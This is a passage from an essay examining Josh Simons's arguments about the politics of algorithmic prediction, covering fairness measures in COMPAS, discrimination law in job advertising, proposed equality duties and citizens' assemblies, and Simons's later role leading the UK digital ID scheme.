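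In the online notes *Ethical and Political Issues in Data Mining* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers a similar choice between making a model as accurate as possible for each group and making it equally accurate for all of them. Shalizi instinctively favours the first, since it seems unfair to deliberately make a model worse for some people, but does not find the opposite view absurd and thinks the choice needs an ethical or political argument.

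Someone also has to decide where to set a single threshold, and that decision may matter more than the choice between measures. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even short jail stays were so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who are dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, a court with a perfectly calibrated score and one threshold for everyone should detain almost nobody based on that score.

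What happens after a flag is also a choice. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson opposes adjusting algorithms by race and proposes responding to high risk with support instead. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* makes a similar argument about patrols, favouring responses other than enforcement. As in Allegheny, a wrongful flag does less harm when it brings help, such as a lift to court, so the gap between 40% and 10% would matter less, though the measures would still conflict.

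Simons's conclusion holds up under this test, though the COMPAS debate has made the choice between fairness measures seem more important than it is. Calibration is a sensible minimum, and a single threshold is a reasonable default. Adopting both still leaves open what to predict, how much risk justifies detention, and whether to detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

### Narayanan's category error

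The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and doubts that it makes much sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the officials, the rules and the people judged. The algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

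Simons asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and to consider whether it would then be just to jail people for what they might do. One could still object that doing so fails to treat defendants as responsible agents, or that they cannot understand and challenge the score. These objections apply to every defendant, so comparing groups will never reveal them.

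When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the algorithm was no more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within a county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. An audit of the scores alone would not have revealed the disparity.

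But "category error" is too strong. Where judges follow a score closely, people it wrongly labels likely to reoffend go to jail. Narayanan himself gives error rates a role in the textbook he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, though at best as a diagnostic, a sign that the wider system may be discriminatory, and never as a target. ProPublica's finding was a good diagnostic, even if equalising the rates would have been the wrong remedy.

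Narayanan and Simons both think that a purely technical fix hides a political choice. Klikauer quotes Simons as calling machine learning "about society, not mathematics" (p. 47), and Narayanan holds that people should decide how much disparity to accept through democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections.

They differ over which harms to prioritize. Simons and Frankel are mainly concerned with inequalities that keep some groups from taking part in public life as equals. Narayanan thinks comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from other questions, such as whether a tool works at all and whether people can appeal. Their views are closer on criminal justice, because Simons and Frankel count freedom from arbitrary treatment by law enforcement as fundamental to citizenship, and a score that nobody can contest looks fairly arbitrary.

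Simons and Narayanan disagree more deeply about having to state goals in advance, which Simons regards as an opportunity and Narayanan as a critical weakness. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they rank freedom against security only by choosing between actual policies. If officials can't state their values in advance, engineers may end up doing it for them and pick whatever is convenient. Narayanan says something like this happened with organ transplants, where algorithms came to favour utilitarian considerations, such as the number of lives saved, without much public awareness or debate.

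COMPAS is a better case for Simons, at least in part. Journalists could check its recorded scores, and an argument followed about errors that courts had been making all along. Shalizi points out that nobody has comparable error rates for judges. But the argument began only after ProPublica obtained the scores and matched them to later arrests, when judges had already been using them for years.

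## Why Simons wants democratic institutions to decide

ProPublica's reporters could start a public argument about COMPAS, but they had no authority to settle it. Simons wants democratic institutions to have that authority, over private companies as well as public agencies. The claim that prediction is political isn't enough to justify this. Interest rates also leave some people better off and others worse off, yet many democracies keep elected politicians from setting them. Someone could agree with Simons about targets and thresholds and still want a panel of statisticians and judges to choose them.

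### The missing premise

Simons's argument also needs a premise about who is entitled to decide, and he bases it on political equality, which he and Frankel use to mean the condition in which all citizens can take part in public life and self-government as equals. Engineers know how to lower an error rate, but that knowledge gives them no special right to decide how many families should be investigated needlessly so that the county finds one more child in danger. A company's owners may run many parts of their business as they like, but the people whose job prospects depend on its software never gave them authority over those prospects.

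Simons and Frankel take much of this from the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Allen thinks that rights against interference and the freedom to take part in government support each other, and that recent philosophers have wrongly treated the former as more basic. The right of assembly, for example, protects people from the state and also lets them organize to hold it to account. Allen adds that social and economic injustice can erode political equality even where everybody has a vote, which is why a job advertisement can matter to democracy.

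In Boston Review, Hu traces the spirit of the book to the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a task that is never finished. Simons accordingly cares less about which values a tool favours today than about whether people can keep examining and changing them. This also matters in practice because the right threshold can change, as it may have when Allegheny County began offering families help during investigations.

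Simons uses political equality both as a goal for predictive systems and as a claim about who should design them. A system can satisfy one without the other. A wise official could order a fairer advertising system without consulting anyone, and a properly run vote could approve one that pushes women further out of public life. Only the claim about who should design the systems is a reason for democratic institutions to decide, and it is the more controversial of the two.

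### The job advertisements and discrimination law

In Simons and Frankel's job advertising example, the engineers find that the best way to narrow the gap between women and men is to include gender in the model. The company's lawyers then explain that US anti-discrimination law prohibits this.

Adding gender to the model would not be enough by itself, and could even widen the gap, because the model might learn that women click less often on better-paid jobs. The engineers would have to use gender to correct the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software shows a well-paid job to anyone with at least a 3% predicted chance of clicking, and that 200 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men qualify. The engineers could instead show it to the 350 women and the 350 men with the highest scores, which might move the cut-off to 2.5% for women and 3.5% for men. A man who scores 3.2% would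 then no longer see the job, and a woman who scores 2.7% would, only because of their gender.

Anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not use protected traits, rules this out. Anti-subordination, the principle that decisions should not entrench some groups' power over others, supports it, because the original system helped keep women in worse jobs.

Anti-classification and anti-subordination often lead to the same judgment. A shop sign that bars Black customers violates both. A literacy test for a job is harder to judge. Under anti-classification, the judgment depends on whether the employer has a legitimate reason for the test or is using it as a cover for racial discrimination, whereas under anti-subordination it depends on how the test affects relations of power. In the job example the principles require opposite actions, and Simons and Frankel think American courts have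 increasingly favored anti-classification.

Something similar reached the courts in 2022, when the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed homes in mostly Black areas to Black users and homes in mostly white areas to white users. Even a company that wants its software to ignore race needs to know or estimate its users' race to check for a pattern like this.

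Simons and Frankel prefer anti-subordination on grounds of political equality. When unequal access to jobs or housing threatens to keep a group out of public life, they think an institution may treat people differently to remove the barrier. Such treatment may help only the disadvantaged group, and only when the inequality threatens people's standing as citizens. Their example of an inequality that does not obviously threaten that standing is a baker who refuses to make wedding cakes for gay couples. This is a poor example, because they treat the shop sign as racial domination even though it also concerned ordinary purchases.

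A defender of anti-classification will object that the man who scored 3.2% may be poor and out of work, and did nothing to cause the pattern in the clicks. The best reply is that he did nothing to earn his advantage under the old system either, and that nobody has a right to see an advertisement because software expects them to click on it. This reply is much weaker in a bail court, where separate thresholds would determine who goes to jail, so anti-subordination is easier to defend when an institution is handing out opportunities than when it is taking away someone's liberty.

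### Who would do what

In the book, Simons proposes that the legislature pass an AI Equality Act to impose positive equality duties on institutions that use predictive tools. As Simons and Frankel describe them, these duties would require the job advertising company to study how its system affects different groups, compare other designs and take reasonable steps to address the disparities. If the company had strong evidence that using gender would reduce the disparities, the law would presume that it was allowed to do so. The existing ban on discrimination would cover only direct discrimination, and the new duties would cover everything else the ban covers now.

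Before launching a system, an institution would write an equality impact assessment, much as builders of infrastructure assess environmental harm. A regulator could ask to see the assessment, demand data to verify it, and use fines or tax breaks to encourage compliance. The regulator could be an existing body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, or a new AI Platform Agency. Facebook or a mortgage lender might have to assess every major system and regularly submit the results, while a start-up might only have to complete one assessment a year and keep it on file.

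*Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021) describes a milder, industry-led approach that would allow, but not require, institutions in a few specified fields to use protected traits to reduce inequality. That would satisfy the lawyers in the example, but a company that earned more from the old model would have little reason to change it.

Simons and Frankel are not clear about how strong their proposed duty is. In one place, an institution has to show that it took reasonable steps "to consider how best to advance equality". In another, it has to make reasonable efforts to build a system that reduces inequality. A company could meet the first, weaker version by producing a well-written document without changing its software.

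Citizens also have little role in this scheme, because companies write the assessments and a regulator reads them. The book goes further. According to Hu, it calls for lawmakers to "embed forms of participatory decision-making every step of the way." Its suggestions include citizens' assemblies and smaller meetings between different parts of civil society.

Simons's most ambitious plan is for Facebook and Google. In Brookings' *Utilities for democracy*, he and Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook adviser, argue that the two companies run part of the infrastructure of public debate and that governments should regulate them as public utilities. Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook at the time. He told CJR's *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities"?* (2020) that the Progressive-era idea of public utilities offered a way to think about how different corporations threaten democracy.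 In the book, Simons adds that state-appointed regulators would have too much power over public debate if they alone controlled these companies. He therefore proposes "democratic utilities", in which citizens would help design the systems and a firewall would separate digital infrastructure from advertising revenue.

### How far current law goes

Simons and Frankel suggest building on Britain's existing public sector equality duty. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give "due regard" to eliminating unlawful discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity and fostering good relations between groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. But the duty covers private companies only when they carry out public functions, so it would apply to a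 police force's crime map but not to Facebook's job advertisements.

The EU's AI Act requires some institutions to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act counts software that targets job advertisements as high-risk, but the duty to assess falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary social media company would not have to do an assessment. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, possibly until December 2027.

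American federal policy has moved away from what Simons proposes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine. The order could not remove it from employment law, because Congress had written it into statute, so workers could still sue. Simons and Frankel also want a narrower ban on discrimination, but only if positive duties replace what the ban no longer covers, and the order created no such duties.

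### Objections to letting citizens decide

The American case illustrates an old worry that democratic majorities can choose unjust systems. Voters elected the president who issued that order. A town might also vote to send predictive patrols into its poorest neighbourhood and keep them there. Simons can reply that a system that drives residents out of public life violates political equality, so a democracy should forbid it even if a majority votes for it. But then a court or regulator must be able to overrule the majority. Simons also holds that political equality is "political all the way down", and the town could sincerely argue that safer streets help poor residents take part in public life.

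Simons's remaining defence is that voters can reverse their mistakes. That does little for someone who loses a job in the meantime, but a company offers them even less, because its engineers can be just as unjust and nobody can vote them out.

Citizens may also lack the time and expertise to govern these systems. Facebook began letting users vote on site policies in 2009, but fewer than 1% took part in the last vote in 2012. Random selection partly solves this problem, because a small group can study an issue for everyone else. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac describes Simons and Ghosh's proposal for a citizen council as brief and develops a similar idea in more detail. Randomly chosen citizens would sit on boards inside the largest platforms and make binding decisions about the platforms' ranking algorithms. Each board would handle a single issue and hold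 adversarial proceedings, partly so that its members depend less on technical experts.

How much expertise citizens need depends on the decision. They don't need to read code to judge whether missing a child in danger is seven times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. But an assembly in Allegheny might never have asked about the rule that gives a whole household the label of its highest-scoring child. Auditors showed how much that rule mattered only after obtaining the model's weights.

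AI could help more people take part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how programmes such as Engaged California, which asked residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, can sort thousands of contributions into themes while preserving minority views. By Simons's argument, though, someone must choose how the software groups those views, and that choice may also be political.

Expert regulators would probably be better at finding hidden rules and checking a company's data, and Simons and Frankel give them that work. But regulators can't use that expertise to decide how to weigh one family's harm against another's. Aytac also warns that politicians who control what people see online could protect themselves from criticism. This argument is strong for search engines and social media but weak for child protection, because the state already runs it.

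The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to citizens' assemblies because voters cannot hold their randomly selected members to account at an election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on temporary assemblies and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics. It therefore seems safer for an assembly to advise on how to weigh the errors and for elected representatives to decide, at least where the state already runs the service.

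### Profit and power

Hu accepts Simons's aims but doubts that his reforms can achieve them. Companies that profit from predictive systems can also obstruct regulation, and Simons says only in passing that democracy should come before capitalism. Klikauer makes the same complaint more bluntly, mocking the liberal belief that all will be fine once the state regulates corporations. Yet he finds Simons's suggestion to treat Google and Facebook as utilities surprisingly good.

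This objection is about whether the reforms could happen, not whether they would be right. Simons can point out that earlier reformers brought powerful railway companies under regulation, but he needs to explain who would force the change. Another danger is that large companies would accept the new rules and benefit from them. The writer Cory Doctorow told CJR that costly regulation tends to protect monopolies because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Simons and Frankel partly address this by proposing lighter duties for small companies.

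*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy 2025) gives a fuller account of who might force the change. Kasy argues that whoever controls data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy chooses what AI systems maximise. Persuading engineers to act ethically will not achieve much, because their employers must make a profit. Kasy looks instead to people with leverage over those employers, such as unions that can strike, consumers who can boycott, journalists, judges and politicians.

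Kasy and Simons both want democratic control, and Kasy also thinks ordinary people can understand the basic ideas of AI well enough to take part. Simons starts from whether people can live together as equal citizens, while Kasy starts from whether AI serves the welfare of the people it affects. Kasy would give those people a say at work and globally, as well as through national governments. On Kasy's view, a warehouse worker has a claim to help decide what the warehouse's software maximises, even if the worker cannot vote in that country.

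Kasy also explains why giving individuals rights over their own data is not an adequate substitute for democratic control. Machine learning finds patterns across people, so a company can use what some people reveal to make predictions about others who reveal nothing. A woman who keeps her clicks private may still be shown worse jobs because of what other women clicked on. This argument supports Simons's preference for rules that cover whole systems over individual remedies, without relying on his more demanding ideas about citizenship.

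Like Simons, Kasy leaves much of the institutional design open, though his book discusses random selection and liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust.

### Simons in government

As an MP, Simons called Westminster's reliance on Elon Musk's platform X "totally wrong", which fits his concern about private control of public debate. His main work on technology as a minister was the digital ID scheme. An ID scheme doesn't have to involve prediction, but it raises the same question of who decides how institutions use people's data.

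The government announced its digital ID scheme before consulting the public. In September 2025, the prime minister said digital ID would become mandatory for right-to-work checks, and nearly three million people signed a petition against it, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK PM appointing MP Josh Simons lead for national digital ID* reported that Simons told a parliamentary hearing that December that the government planned neither to create a new central database nor to outsource the technology. He took charge of the scheme in January 2026, and his remit included the public consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Josh Simons to lead digital ID scheme* (2026). The government dropped the compulsory element that month, and Simons resigned shortly before the consultation opened in March.

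The consultation included a panel similar to the assemblies in his book. *People's Panel on digital ID* explains that organisers would choose a broadly representative group of volunteers, give them balanced information and hold seven workshops. It is not clear whether Simons helped plan it. Darren Jones, the cabinet minister leading the rollout, admitted that the panel was "a gamble", according to PoliticsHome. But Biometric Update's *UK digital ID consultation advances to 120-member People's Panel* reported that the King's Speech had signalled a bill before the panel's 120 members met. The panel was therefore better placed to influence how the scheme would work than whether Britain should have one.

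In March 2026, after leaving government, Simons said that while working at Meta he had repeatedly warned its leaders that its products could be addictive for children. If he did, his experience supports the view that good advice from inside a company cannot replace outside authority.

Stone describes the book as being about machine learning for ranking and automated decisions. Neither the reviews nor the coverage of Simons's time as a minister makes clear whether he would apply its argument to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.
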